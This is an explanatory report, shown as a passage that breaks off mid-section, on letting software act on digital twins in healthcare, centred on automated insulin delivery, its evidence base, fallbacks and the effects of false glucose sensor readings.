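# Letting AI act on digital twins in healthcare and critical infrastructure: safety, accountability and fault tolerance

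## What a digital twin is, and what it means to let one decide

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular thing, such as a jet engine, a power plant or a patient. The model keeps receiving data from that thing and helps someone decide what to do with it. Aerospace engineers did much of the early work, mainly to predict when aircraft parts would need repair. Medical researchers later adopted the idea, hoping to test treatments on the model before trying them on the patient.

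In most such systems, a person reads the model's output and then decides. In some, software makes the decision and carries it out. The best-known medical example is the insulin pump that sets its own dose. This matters for safety because a doctor can ignore a number that looks wrong, but when software acts on the number directly, the error affects the patient or the plant without that check. Safety then depends on the evidence behind the model and on whatever takes over when the model fails.

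### What counts as a twin

*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), written by an expert committee of the US National Academies, is the usual reference for what counts as a digital twin. Its definition, taken mostly from aerospace engineering, requires that a model represent a specific system, be continually updated with data from that system, be able to predict beyond the data it already has, and inform decisions with its predictions. The report also treats two-way interaction as central, in which data flow from the system to the model and the model's output changes what happens to the system.

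A one-off simulation fails the updating test. Suppose a cardiologist builds a model of a patient's heart from one scan, plans one procedure with it and never feeds it another measurement. The model is specific to the patient, but it doesn't change as the patient does. A "digital shadow" is continuously updated with the patient's data, but nothing flows back from it to affect treatment.

The committee accepts a two-way link that runs through a person, as when a doctor reads the prediction and changes the treatment. A stricter engineering definition limits the word "twin" to models that change the physical object without human help. The number of twins counted in medicine depends heavily on which definition people use.

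The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from NASA technology planning co-led by John Vickers and built on Michael Grieves's earlier work on managing a product through its whole life. The techniques behind digital twins are older. Control engineers had long used models to re-plan at every step as new measurements arrived, and weather forecasters had long merged observations into running simulations.

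### How many healthcare twins meet the definition

*A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) collected 149 studies, published between 2017 and 2024, whose authors claimed to have built or evaluated a digital twin of a person. It sorted the studies by what the model actually did.

| What the model was | Studies |
|---|---|
| Digital twin that changes the patient's treatment automatically | 1 |
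| Digital twin whose recommendations a person accepts, changes or rejects | 17 |
| Digital shadow | 14 |
| Model of one patient, used once for a decision | 31 |
| Model of one patient, not used for decisions | 56 |
| General model of human physiology | 15 |
| Group of simulated patients | 15 |

Of the 149 papers, 18 (about 12%) met the National Academies' criteria. These 18 describe fewer distinct systems, because the eight papers on metabolism cover only three models. The only automatic twin was a proposed implanted defibrillator that would learn the normal electrical pattern of the patient's heart, detect a dangerous rhythm, and compute and deliver a shock.

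These counts have limits. The National Academies published their definition in 2024, so most of the researchers were not trying to meet it, and Tudor and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their categories involve judgement. They also looked only at papers that use the term "digital twin", which leaves out most of the machines that already adjust treatment by themselves, because few of their makers need the term. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers those machines in separate guidance. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists ventilators that change their own oxygen settings, pumps that adjust blood-pressure drugs, anaesthesia machines that respond to brain signals, and automatic insulin delivery. A count of one is therefore weak evidence of how much automatic treatment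 exists, and better evidence that people who use the term have seldom built something that acts.

Only two of the 149 papers in the review used the term VVUQ (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification). Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking that the model matches reality closely enough for its purpose, and uncertainty quantification means estimating how far its outputs may be wrong. About two thirds of the papers addressed validation or uncertainty in some form, so the low count partly reflects terminology. But partial treatment is a weak basis for automatic action, and the National Academies committee wrote that a twin without serious VVUQ "is not trustworthy".

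A model can only be validated for a specific context of use, meaning the exact question it is to answer, for whom, and how much the decision depends on the answer. A model that predicts blood pressure well in adults after surgery may be useless for newborns. A twin's validation can also go out of date, because the patient changes, the hospital buys new sensors, and the model updates itself. The committee therefore concluded that VVUQ has to continue for as long as the twin is in use.

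More recent work suggests that the evidence is still limited. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 publications from a literature search up to July 2026, only ten of which were original studies. Models were seldom tested on outside data, and prospective evaluation, in which researchers fix the model first and then follow what happens to patients, was rare at every scale from organs to health systems. One author screened the publications alone and nobody graded the quality of the studies, so this is a rough picture. But it agrees with the prevailing view at the National Academies committee's hearings about three years earlier, which was that publicity for digital twins outweighed the evidence of success.

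Much of the best evidence on letting software make decisions comes from systems that don't meet the strict definition of a digital twin. Developers of insulin pumps test their controllers on simulators that model many invented but realistic patients. Researchers studying sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have learned dosing rules from old hospital records without building a twin of any one patient. These systems are still relevant because they involve choices based on software's predictions of how a body will respond to an action, which is the step that makes a twin dangerous or useful.

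*AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that strict twins of whole patients will never exist, because doctors can observe too little of a patient, too irregularly, for any model to stay fully synchronised. It argues that more computing power will not fix this. It suggests the term "digital cousin" for what developers can build, meaning a model coupled to the patient and good for certain stated decisions. The argument is conceptual, and it applies less to some diseases than others. The preprint itself treats heart disease and diabetes as comparatively favourable cases, since sensors deliver dense data and the physiology is fairly well understood.

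### One turn of the loop

One example is a pump that infuses a drug to keep up the blood pressure of a patient in intensive care. The software repeats the same cycle throughout the treatment, and each step can fail in a different way.

The cycle starts with a measurement, such as a blood pressure reading from a sensor connected to an artery. If the sensor hangs below the level of the heart, the reading is too high, and a small clot in the line flattens the signal. An attacker might also feed the twin fake readings, as the National Academies committee warned.

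Next the software estimates the patient's state, which is a different thing from the reading. Low pressure can come from blood loss or from blood vessels that have opened too wide, and the two conditions call for different treatment. *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* puts the problem into a short formalism. Let xₜ be the true state of the patient at time t, which nobody observes, and let uₜ be the treatment. The readings are then

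yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ, εₜ),

where ε stands for noise and everything the model leaves out. From the readings and treatments so far the twin can compute only a probability distribution over possible states, p(xₜ | y₁…yₜ, u₁…uₜ). Sometimes quite different states fit the same readings about equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and more readings of the same kind may not cure it. Software that reports a single best estimate hides the problem.

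The software then simulates its options. It runs the model forward,

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ηₜ),

with η for random influences on the body and errors in the model, once for each dose it might give. Everything now depends on whether f is right about the effect of changing u. That property is treatment-response validity, and a good forecasting record does not establish it. In hospital records the patients on the highest doses are usually the sickest, so a model that has learned only from such records may forecast their deaths accurately and still be wrong about what a lower dose would have done. Azamfirei and colleagues make this the central distinction of their review and add that developers who claim to support treatment choice seldom state the causal assumptions that the claim needs.

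The software needs a rule for ranking the simulated futures. If the rule considers only whether blood pressure stays on target, the software may choose a dose so large that it cuts the blood supply to the fingers and gut. The rule also has to weigh average results against the risk of disaster. The dose with the best average result may carry a small chance of disaster that a dose with a slightly worse average avoids, and modelling can't determine how much average benefit to give up to avoid that risk.

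The decision then has to be carried out in the physical world. If the syringe is empty or the tube is kinked, the software records a dose that never arrived. An attacker could pose as the twin and send their own command. When a nurse gives the dose, the system also depends on how quickly and accurately the nurse acts.

Finally the sensor reads the pressure again. If the software overestimates how fast the drug works, it will raise the dose when the reading shows no improvement, then raise it again before the first increase has taken effect. The pressure overshoots, and the correction may overshoot in the other direction. Over a longer period, the software's treatment choices also shape the data that later update the model, so the patients in the new data no longer resemble those on whom the developers validated the model. Patients, equipment and medical practice change for other reasons as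 well, and the resulting loss of accuracy over time is called model drift.

### Four grades of decision authority

Decision authority is the power to have an action carried out. The National Academies committee distinguished decision support for a human, decisions that human and twin share, and full automation. Mazuz and Biswas (2026), in *Towards the future of personalized medicine*, draw a similar scale from human-led to twin-led control and ask when a twin should inform, recommend or act. It helps to split "act" in two, which gives four grades:

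1. The software informs. It displays an estimate or a forecast, such as a likely fall in pressure within the hour, and proposes nothing.
2. The software recommends. It names a dose, and the dose stays as it was unless a person accepts the change.
3. The software acts unless stopped. It announces or begins the change, and a person can cancel it.
4. The software acts alone. People set its limits beforehand, and nobody reviews the individual doses.

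A recommendation and an action that someone can cancel may look almost identical on a screen. But if the nurse is busy with another patient and doesn't respond, the system will go ahead with a dose change it has announced, but not one it has only recommended. The right to cancel is also useful only if there is enough time to use it, and there may be very little for a drug that works within a minute or two.

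One device can have different grades of autonomy in different conditions. It might adjust a dose on its own within a narrow band, request approval outside that band, and only raise an alarm when the readings make no sense. It is therefore useful to ask which actions the device may take, and in which conditions. Legal duties also depend on this, and American and European law divide them differently.

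The case for giving a digital twin more authority is strongest where people are too slow or too busy. FDA notes that automatic control can deliver therapy when there is no time for manual control, and can free staff from constant small readjustments. In the same guidance, FDA warns that less clinician involvement creates new hazards, including flaws in the algorithm, operation that users cannot follow, and automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own information should make them doubt it.

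Human judgement adds safety only to the extent that people catch the software's errors, and automation bias can make them less likely to. This weakens a common argument, made by Tudor and colleagues among others, that systems with a human in the loop can tolerate more uncertainty because human judgement adds a layer of safety. A doctor who approves every recommendation still has formal authority, but in practice the software is acting alone.

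Mazuz and Biswas would allow a twin to act by itself only where risk is low and certainty is high, with a human veto whenever the predicted harm passes a set threshold. This seems sensible in principle, but if the twin itself predicts the harm, the veto won't be triggered when the twin confidently underestimates it. The trigger therefore needs a source of information that does not share the twin's mistakes.

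### Faults, fallbacks and safe states

Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signals have dealt with unreliable parts for decades, and their vocabulary also applies to digital twins. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a cracked sensor cable. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as a false pressure value in memory. A failure occurs when the error affects the service the system delivers, for example when a patient gets the wrong dose. Many errors never cause a failure, and a fault can lie dormant for years, like a bug in code that runs only at extremely low pressures.

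Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present, and it begins with detecting those faults. The software can check a sensor reading against the physically possible range, a second sensor, or the twin's own prediction. The last check is an advantage of having a twin, because a sharp drop in the reading when the twin predicted no change shows that something is wrong. The problem may be in the cable or in the patient, though, and treating a real collapse as a sensor fault could kill the patient.

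Redundancy means having more than one of whatever might break. With three sensors, the software can ignore one whose reading differs from the other two. This works for parts that break independently but does little for design mistakes, since three copies of the same program contain the same bug and will produce the same wrong output. Two models trained on the same misleading records have the same problem.

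When the main software fails or its output becomes too uncertain, a simpler controller, a fixed setting or a person takes over as the fallback. FDA defines the fallback mode of a closed-loop device, in wording reproduced by RegDesk, as the state the device enters when it stops operating "due to the detection of a fault". If the device detects no fault, no fallback starts, and a twin that is wrong about how a drug works may produce numbers that look normal. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026), a review of earlier reviews across 13 fields, reports that many twin systems have no redundancy and no automatic switch to a backup, and that a network outage or a broken sensor can stop the model from matching the object it represents.

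The best fallback leads to a safe state, in which no serious harm follows for a known time. For example, a factory robot that loses its sensors can stop, which disrupts production but hurts nobody. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the factory gives up availability (readiness to deliver the service) but keeps safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences).

The patient on the blood-pressure drug may not be able to make that trade. If the pump stops, blood pressure can fall within minutes. If the pump holds the last dose, that dose may be wrong as soon as the patient's condition changes, and it was already wrong if it was based on a false reading. Calling a nurse helps if one is free and can quickly work out what the software has been doing. Each of these fallbacks is a treatment with its own risks, and losing the software is itself dangerous. Other patients can manage for hours without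 the device, so how much authority the software should have depends a good deal on how long the patient can safely go without it.

Developers of safety-critical systems combine these considerations in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pump, that argument would have to cover every step of the loop at the level of authority the software has, and the minutes after the software disengages.

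## Insulin pumps that set the dose themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they need a supply of it day and night. Too little insulin lets acids build up in the blood within hours, a condition called ketoacidosis that can be fatal. Too much can lower glucose so far that the person becomes confused, has a seizure or passes out. The right dose changes with food, exercise, sleep and illness, and for decades patients worked it out themselves several times a day.

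Automated insulin delivery systems use software to control part of a patient's insulin dosing. The FDA approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Current systems adjust the dose every few minutes without human approval. The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) reports that more than 1.4 million people use glucose sensors and automated delivery.

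### One control cycle

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a pump delivers insulin through a thin tube, and a control algorithm connects the two. Cambridge University Hospitals tells patients that the pump delivers insulin in three ways: a continuous background supply (the basal rate), doses for meals, and doses that correct high glucose. In most systems the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, which is why engineers call them "hybrid" closed loops.

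Control-IQ, the algorithm in pumps made by the American company Tandem, is a well-documented example. It runs through the same steps every five minutes.

The software first estimates the patient's state. The sensor supplies the glucose value, but nothing measures the insulin in the body, so the software calculates the "active insulin", which the pump has delivered but which has not finished working. It does this from its own delivery record and an assumed duration of action. A worksheet for clinicians by PANTHER, a diabetes technology programme, gives that duration as five hours and notes that users cannot change it.

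Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, as Tandem Diabetes Care's *Impact of Treatment Values on Control-IQ Technology* describes. It leaves the basal rate alone if the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), raises the rate above 160, lowers it below 112.5 and stops delivery below 70. It can also add a separate correction dose if the prediction exceeds 180.

According to a reference sheet from Tandem Diabetes Care, the software gives only 60% of the correction dose it calculates, and none within 60 minutes of an earlier dose, even a cancelled one. It also gives no automatic corrections while the Sleep setting is on. The cycle starts again when a new reading arrives, five minutes after the last one.

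### Why give only 60% of the dose?

Suppose a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 110 mg/dL. The pump is set with a correction factor, also called insulin sensitivity, of 50 mg/dL, which means one unit of insulin is expected to lower this patient's glucose by that amount. Lowering glucose by 140 mg/dL therefore takes 140 / 50 = 2.8 units. The patient already has 1.5 units of active insulin, so the pump computes a correction of 1.3 units.

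If the setting is wrong and each unit actually lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL, the full 2.8 units will lower it by 196, to a dangerous 54 mg/dL. If the controller gives only 60% of the correction, the new dose is 0.78 units and the total is 2.28. Glucose then falls by about 160 and ends near 90. If the setting was right, the smaller dose leaves the patient at 136 instead of 110, and later cycles can correct the difference.

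In general, if G is current glucose, T the target, A the active insulin, s the assumed sensitivity, S the true one and k the fraction delivered, glucose ends at

G − S × (A + k × [(G − T)/s − A]).

This calculation leaves out food and changes in the basal rate, but it shows how much error the rule can tolerate. With the full correction, this patient stays above 70 mg/dL only if the true sensitivity is below about 64. With 60% of the correction, the limit rises to about 79. The rule therefore roughly doubles how far off the sensitivity setting can be before the patient has a low. It doesn't reduce the effect of the 1.5 units already in the body. If the patient had 2.8 units of active insulin, the controller would add nothing, and glucose would still fall to 54. The software can stop the basal supply when it predicts a low, but it can't remove insulin already delivered.

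Tandem's documentation confirms the 60% figure and the target of 110. Unlike in the example, the prediction triggers the correction, and the current reading alone does not. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* states that the rule still holds in the newer Control-IQ+. It also reports that a correction factor below 1580 divided by the patient's total daily insulin is associated with better glucose control and no more time spent low. For patients who struggle to dose for meals, it suggests that clinicians go below 1500 divided by the same total. For someone on 32 units a day, the first formula gives 49 mg/dL per unit, close to the example. But the 60% is a fraction of a dose that depends on this setting, so a lower, more aggressive factor makes the automatic correction larger and reduces the margin.

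### Which controllers predict

Commercial systems differ in how far ahead they predict glucose levels and in what they are allowed to do. Stony Brook Medicine and ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, have comparison sheets that cover the main systems.

| System | Basis for the dose | Automatic correction doses |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ (Tandem) | Glucose predicted 30 minutes ahead | At most one an hour, if the prediction is above 180 mg/dL |
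| Omnipod 5 (Insulet) | Glucose predicted 60 minutes ahead | None, but the basal rate can rise to four times its usual level |
| MiniMed 780G (Medtronic) | Mainly the current reading, its recent course and insulin already given | As often as every five minutes, if glucose is above 120 mg/dL |
| iLet (Beta Bionics) | A predictive model that adapts to the patient | All of them, and the meal doses too |

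The Medtronic controller uses proportional-integral-derivative control, an old method that also runs thermostats and factory valves. It responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been there and how fast it is moving. It doses patients automatically but, unlike a digital twin, doesn't simulate the results of different doses. Users of the iLet don't count carbohydrates. They only announce a meal and say roughly how large it is compared with usual.

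### Three hundred virtual patients

Developers used to test a new controller on animals before trying it on people. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator, built by researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of the animal tests. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its equations, which represent the stomach and gut, the movement of glucose through the body and the action of insulin. The team drew the values in those equations from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes, which gave them 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). They also simulated sensor and pump errors, because a controller has to work even when its readings are imperfect.

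A developer can connect any controller to these virtual patients and test it with any pattern of meals. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that simulating a full day of treatment takes under two seconds. This makes it practical to test a controller on extreme cases that would be unethical to create in a person, such as a large dose of insulin for a meal that the patient then doesn't eat. The 300 simulated people also cover a wider range of insulin needs than a few laboratory animals could.

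The FDA accepted the simulator only as a replacement for the animal stage of testing, and human trials still follow. *Diabetes Technology* explains that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, so the simulator is used to test stability and rule out bad designs. A more recent Virginia project followed this route, testing a neural-network controller only on computers before its first, supervised use in people, according to the study's consent form, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023).

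*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the course of a day, and that the 2017 version added them. The omission mattered because people commonly need more insulin at breakfast than at dinner. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* credits the addition with extending the simulator's validity from single meals to several meals in a row. For about nine years, then, the simulator was valid only for single meals, and developers had to rely on human trials to learn how a controller would cope with a normal day of eating.

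All 300 virtual patients also follow the same equations. If those equations misrepresent how exercise changes the effect of insulin, the error affects every virtual patient, and adding more won't reveal it.

### What the trials in people found

The main trial of Control-IQ, which Sue Brown and colleagues published in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the closed loop or to a pump and sensor without it. The main outcome was time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group.

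Researchers have since tried the same approach on other groups. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a systematic review published in August 2026, includes a 13-week trial by Wadwa and colleagues in 102 children aged two to five. Time in range rose from about 57% to 69% with Control-IQ and from 55% to 56% with standard care, a difference of roughly three hours a day. Small children are a hard test for these systems because they eat unpredictably and need tiny doses. Tandem Diabetes Care's user guide for one version of the algorithm warned against use in children as young as those in the trial, setting minimums of six years of age, 25 kilograms and 10 units of insulin a day.

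People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. In the largest trial in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, 319 of them used either Control-IQ+ or their existing insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, had fallen from 8.2% to 7.3% with the automated system and from 8.1% to 7.8% without it. Some small groups have been followed for longer. In *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults*, 75 of the 76 French participants in a randomised trial agreed to a 12-month extension, and the only one who left early had moved abroad.

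These trials provide convincing evidence about average glucose but much less about severe lows and ketoacidosis, which are so rare that a few hundred people will have only a handful of cases over a few months. The best evidence on those comes from ordinary use. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports a study ordered under Section 522, which lets FDA require a manufacturer to keep studying a device after approval. Tandem invited new customers by email between August 2020 and March 2022, which brought in people who were not patients of expert clinics. They had fewer severe lows and cases of ketoacidosis than historical data would predict. But the study had no randomised comparison group, and customers who answer a manufacturer's email may well be more careful than those who don't.

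### What FDA requires, and what happens when the sensor stops

When FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a new device category, the interoperable automated glycaemic controller. This is software that calculates doses and sends commands to a connected pump, which may come from another company. The manufacturer must supply clinical data from the kind of people who will use the controller and show that they can operate it safely. It must also specify which sensors and pumps may connect, secure the communication between them, and demonstrate that treatment stays safe when that communication fails. FDA's companion rule for pumps gives the example of a pump returning to a safe, preprogrammed rate.

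After about 20 minutes without sensor readings, Control-IQ stops adjusting the dose and the pump returns to the basal rates in the user's settings. The user can then measure glucose with a finger prick and dose by hand. This is a good fallback because pump users managed with fixed basal rates for decades before closed loops existed. The patient can continue this way for hours, whereas the patient on a blood-pressure drug has only minutes.

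However, the fallback becomes less reliable the longer the software runs. The software compensates for basal rates that are too high or too low, so the user may not notice that they need changing. When the sensor fails, the pump goes back to rates that may no longer suit the patient. These rates therefore need to be kept up to date, even when the software seems to be working well.

FDA's 2023 guidance covers closed-loop devices in general and, like all FDA guidance, does not bind manufacturers. The fallback it describes works only if the device detects a fault, which is easy when the signal is missing and much harder when a false reading looks normal.

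### The Virginia trial of personal twins

The systems described so far don't need a detailed model of the individual patient. Researchers at the University of Virginia, where Control-IQ originated, have tested what such a model adds. UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025) reports that most users of automated delivery improve at first, then stop improving at a time in range of 70% to 75%. The researchers suspected that this happens because people don't adapt well to how the system behaves.

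Adaptive Biobehavioral Control fits a version of the Virginia and Padova model to each person's pump and sensor data and keeps this digital twin on a remote server. Every two weeks, the software uses the twin to work out better pump settings, such as the basal rates and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. The user can also replay past days with different settings. For example, someone who keeps waking up with high glucose can raise the overnight basal rate in the simulation and see what their glucose might have been on those nights.

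The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, sets out the design. The 72 participants were adults aged up to 70 who used Tandem pumps, and each of them went through three phases:

1. Two weeks with Control-IQ alone.
2. Four weeks with Control-IQ and an information tool, which displayed their time in range, risk of highs and lows, and daily patterns but suggested nothing.
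3. Sixteen weeks with Control-IQ, the information tool and the twin.

Half the participants went through the phases in this order and half in reverse. Everyone knew which phase they were in. According to an earlier copy of the entry on trials.co, the primary comparison was between the last four weeks with the twin and the two weeks with Control-IQ alone.

Average time in range was 72% with Control-IQ alone and 77% with the twin, a gain of about 70 minutes a day. HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* adds that the risk of lows did not increase, the researchers recorded no adverse events, and one person dropped out for unrelated reasons. Participants with the poorest control at the start seemed to gain the most. The information tool by itself made no difference.

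This improves on a treatment that already worked well, and it is among the better evidence for a medical twin of any kind. Some features of the trial make the size and cause of the improvement less certain. Participants had 16 weeks to get used to the twin, but the researchers measured the ordinary closed loop for only two weeks. Benefits also lasted up to six weeks after the researchers switched the twin off, so people who had the twin first carried some of its benefit into the comparison phases. This would tend to make the twin look less effective than it was.

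The design also can't separate the effect of the software's suggestions from that of the replay tool, since participants always had both. Press coverage gives much of the credit to the replay, which may be right, but better settings alone could have produced the same result. An earlier pilot doesn't resolve this. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) of Automated Insulin Delivery*, both of its groups (31 people in all) received the suggestions and the replay tool, and only the information module differed.

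The absence of adverse events is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Seventy-two people used the twin for 16 weeks, or about 22 years of use in total, so a true rate of up to about 13 events per 100 people per year would still be statistically plausible. The trial also excluded people with recent ketoacidosis, a recent severe low or a seizure disorder, who are the most likely to be harmed by a bad setting. The University of Virginia had a stake in the outcome. Its consent form, *Adaptive Behavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System* (2024), told participants that the university owned the patent and might make money from good results. Tandem was a collaborator, and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the study.

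### Who approved the changes

The trial's registry entry lists "auto suggestions", and the consent form told participants that the software would suggest changes to their settings. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a 2026 review, likewise describes participants making the adjustments after trying them on the twin. UVA Health's announcement, however, states that the technology "optimizes" the insulin system every two weeks, which could suggest that the software changed the settings itself. Neither the registry entry nor the announcement mentions a clinician who had to approve each change.

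In the trial, Control-IQ changed the insulin supply every five minutes on its own, while the twin, which held far more information about the patient, could only recommend new settings. This division makes sense because an error in the settings can last longer. A correction that is half a unit too large wears off in about five hours, and the controller can cut the basal supply in the meantime. A wrong setting distorts every dose until someone changes it, possibly for two weeks.

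The replay tool is meant to help the person who approves a setting judge it. Clinical Insider's *Digital twins could help patients get more from automated insulin delivery* (2025) quotes the researchers describing the ordinary algorithm as "complex and virtually incomprehensible" to its users. A replay shows the user a predicted consequence, which is easier to judge than a number. But the same twin produces both the replay and the recommendation, so if it models this person's response to insulin incorrectly, it will recommend a bad setting and then show a reassuring simulation of it. A replay also depends on assumptions about behaviour. Suppose the user drank juice one night to treat low glucose. With less insulin, they would not have needed the juice, so a replay with less insulin will show glucose that is too high unless the software removes the juice.

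Such an error is caught by tracking the patient's actual glucose over the following days and applying rules about when to stop. The changes made to the pilot's protocol for the FDA include a rule to halt the study after three severe lows or three cases of ketoacidosis (Olson and Oliveri, 2021).

Some developers have already chosen not to require human approval of settings. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its basal rate from the patient's total daily insulin each time the user changes the disposable pump. In a 13-week trial completed by 35 adults, software on a phone updated the settings automatically every week.

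Most other work on diabetes twins is at an earlier stage. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management* (Sarani Rad, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2026) found 28 studies published up to April 2025. Researchers had validated most of the models on old data or in simulation, there were few clinical trials, and human oversight was rare. Half of the models learned mainly from data, without the physiological equations that the Virginia twin uses. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* argues that developers should check whether such models respond plausibly to insulin before anyone relies on their "what if" answers.

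### Why regulators accepted autonomy here

Insulin can kill within hours, which made it an unlikely drug to automate first, but several features of insulin dosing made it easier to hand over to software.

The most useful advantage is frequent feedback. The controller is trying to change the patient's glucose level, and it gets a new glucose reading every five minutes. If the model is somewhat wrong about a patient, the readings show it the same day. Insulin's delayed action limits this advantage, because a dose given now will still be acting hours later. The active-insulin calculation, the 60% rule and the one-hour wait all deal with this delay.

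Each automatic action is also small. The controller adjusts the background supply of insulin and adds partial corrections, while in most systems the user must still enter the food before the pump gives the largest doses, which are for meals. The iLet divides these tasks differently, but in the first systems regulators saw, the software controlled only part of the treatment. Manufacturers extended its role as evidence came in.

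The task is also narrow. The software adjusts one drug, mostly using one measurement, to reach a target range that doctors agree on. It doesn't have to diagnose anything or weigh one treatment against another. This is also why a fairly crude model is good enough. If the model gets the direction of the effect right and its size roughly right, the controller can correct itself, whereas a single large decision about surgery would depend on the model being right the first time.

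The alternative to automation also mattered. Without the software, patients have to calculate doses themselves from the same sensor's readings, even at night, when they are often asleep. A closed loop only had to be safer than that, and trials could measure whether it was. When the loop stops, patients return to a treatment they already know, with enough time to notice the problem.

The frequent feedback, the prediction, the active limits on the dose and the automatic stop for low glucose all depend on the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too high can make them all fail at once. The fallback will not start as long as readings keep arriving.

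## False glucose readings, software faults and pump security

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors were giving readings below the wearer's true level. The readings arrived on time and looked normal, so no missing-signal alarm went off.

Abbott (2025) found the problem in its own testing and traced it to one of several production lines. That line had made about 3 million sensors for the US market, and by Abbott's estimate about half had already expired or been used. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and of seven deaths, all outside the US. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Abbott reported these harms as associated with the fault, which doesn't prove that a sensor caused each one.

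The 57 US reports from roughly 1.5 million sensors amount to about one report per 26,000 sensors. Many injuries probably go unreported, but the Control-IQ trials were still far too small to detect a problem that rare.

### People acted on the false readings too

The harm FDA describes involves human decisions, because people who saw a false low reading could eat carbohydrates they didn't need, or skip or delay their insulin. They had full authority over their treatment but no better information than a pump would have had.

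The FDA and Abbott told users to check with a finger-prick meter whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. But Abbott sells these sensors as a replacement for finger-prick tests, so a user who follows the normal instructions has no routine second measurement. Users also need to take sugar straight away after a low reading, which leaves little time to question it. In WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), the endocrinologist Vandhna Sharma advises patients to confirm every low reading with a finger prick and to compare readings with how they feel. This advice is sensible, but patients can follow it only if they are awake and thinking clearly.

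McCune Law Group, which represents the plaintiffs in one lawsuit, alleges that a Californian man's sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his glucose was 551, and that he took sugar in response and then died after cardiac arrest. No court finding supports this so far. He died a week before Abbott's announcement, in which the company reported no US deaths.

Neither FDA nor Abbott states whether any of the reported injuries or deaths involved an automatic pump. FDA mentions connected insulin devices only when explaining where to find a sensor's serial number. The question will matter more as manufacturers connect these sensors to automatic pumps. Tandem Diabetes Care has announced Canadian approval to use the Libre 3 Plus with Control-IQ+ and expects to offer the combination there in the second quarter of 2027.

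### A reading 60 mg/dL too low

The published Control-IQ rules show how an automatic controller would respond to such a sensor. Suppose the sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low and glucose is steady, so the 30-minute prediction equals the current reading. As in the earlier example, the correction factor is 50 and the target is 110, but this patient has no active insulin.

| True glucose (mg/dL) | Sensor reading | Action on the false reading | Action on a correct reading |
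|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 65 | Stops insulin | Leaves the basal rate alone |
| 170 | 110 | Lowers the basal rate | Raises the basal rate |
| 200 | 140 | Leaves the basal rate alone | Raises the basal rate and can add a correction of 1.08 units |
| 250 | 190 | Can add a correction of 0.96 units | Can add a correction of 1.68 units |

With this sensor, the controller does not change the basal rate when true glucose is between 172.5 and 220. It therefore tends to raise the patient's glucose into that range and keep it there, while the display shows good control. This is bad for the patient over weeks but unlikely to be an emergency by itself.

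Larger errors make the controller stop insulin at higher glucose levels. If the sensor reads too low by e, the controller stops insulin whenever true glucose is predicted to be below 70 + e. With an error of 200, that threshold is 270. The controller would also have stopped insulin with the figures given in the lawsuit, where the sensor read 68 and the man's glucose was 551. A pump user has no other supply of insulin, so ketoacidosis could follow within hours.

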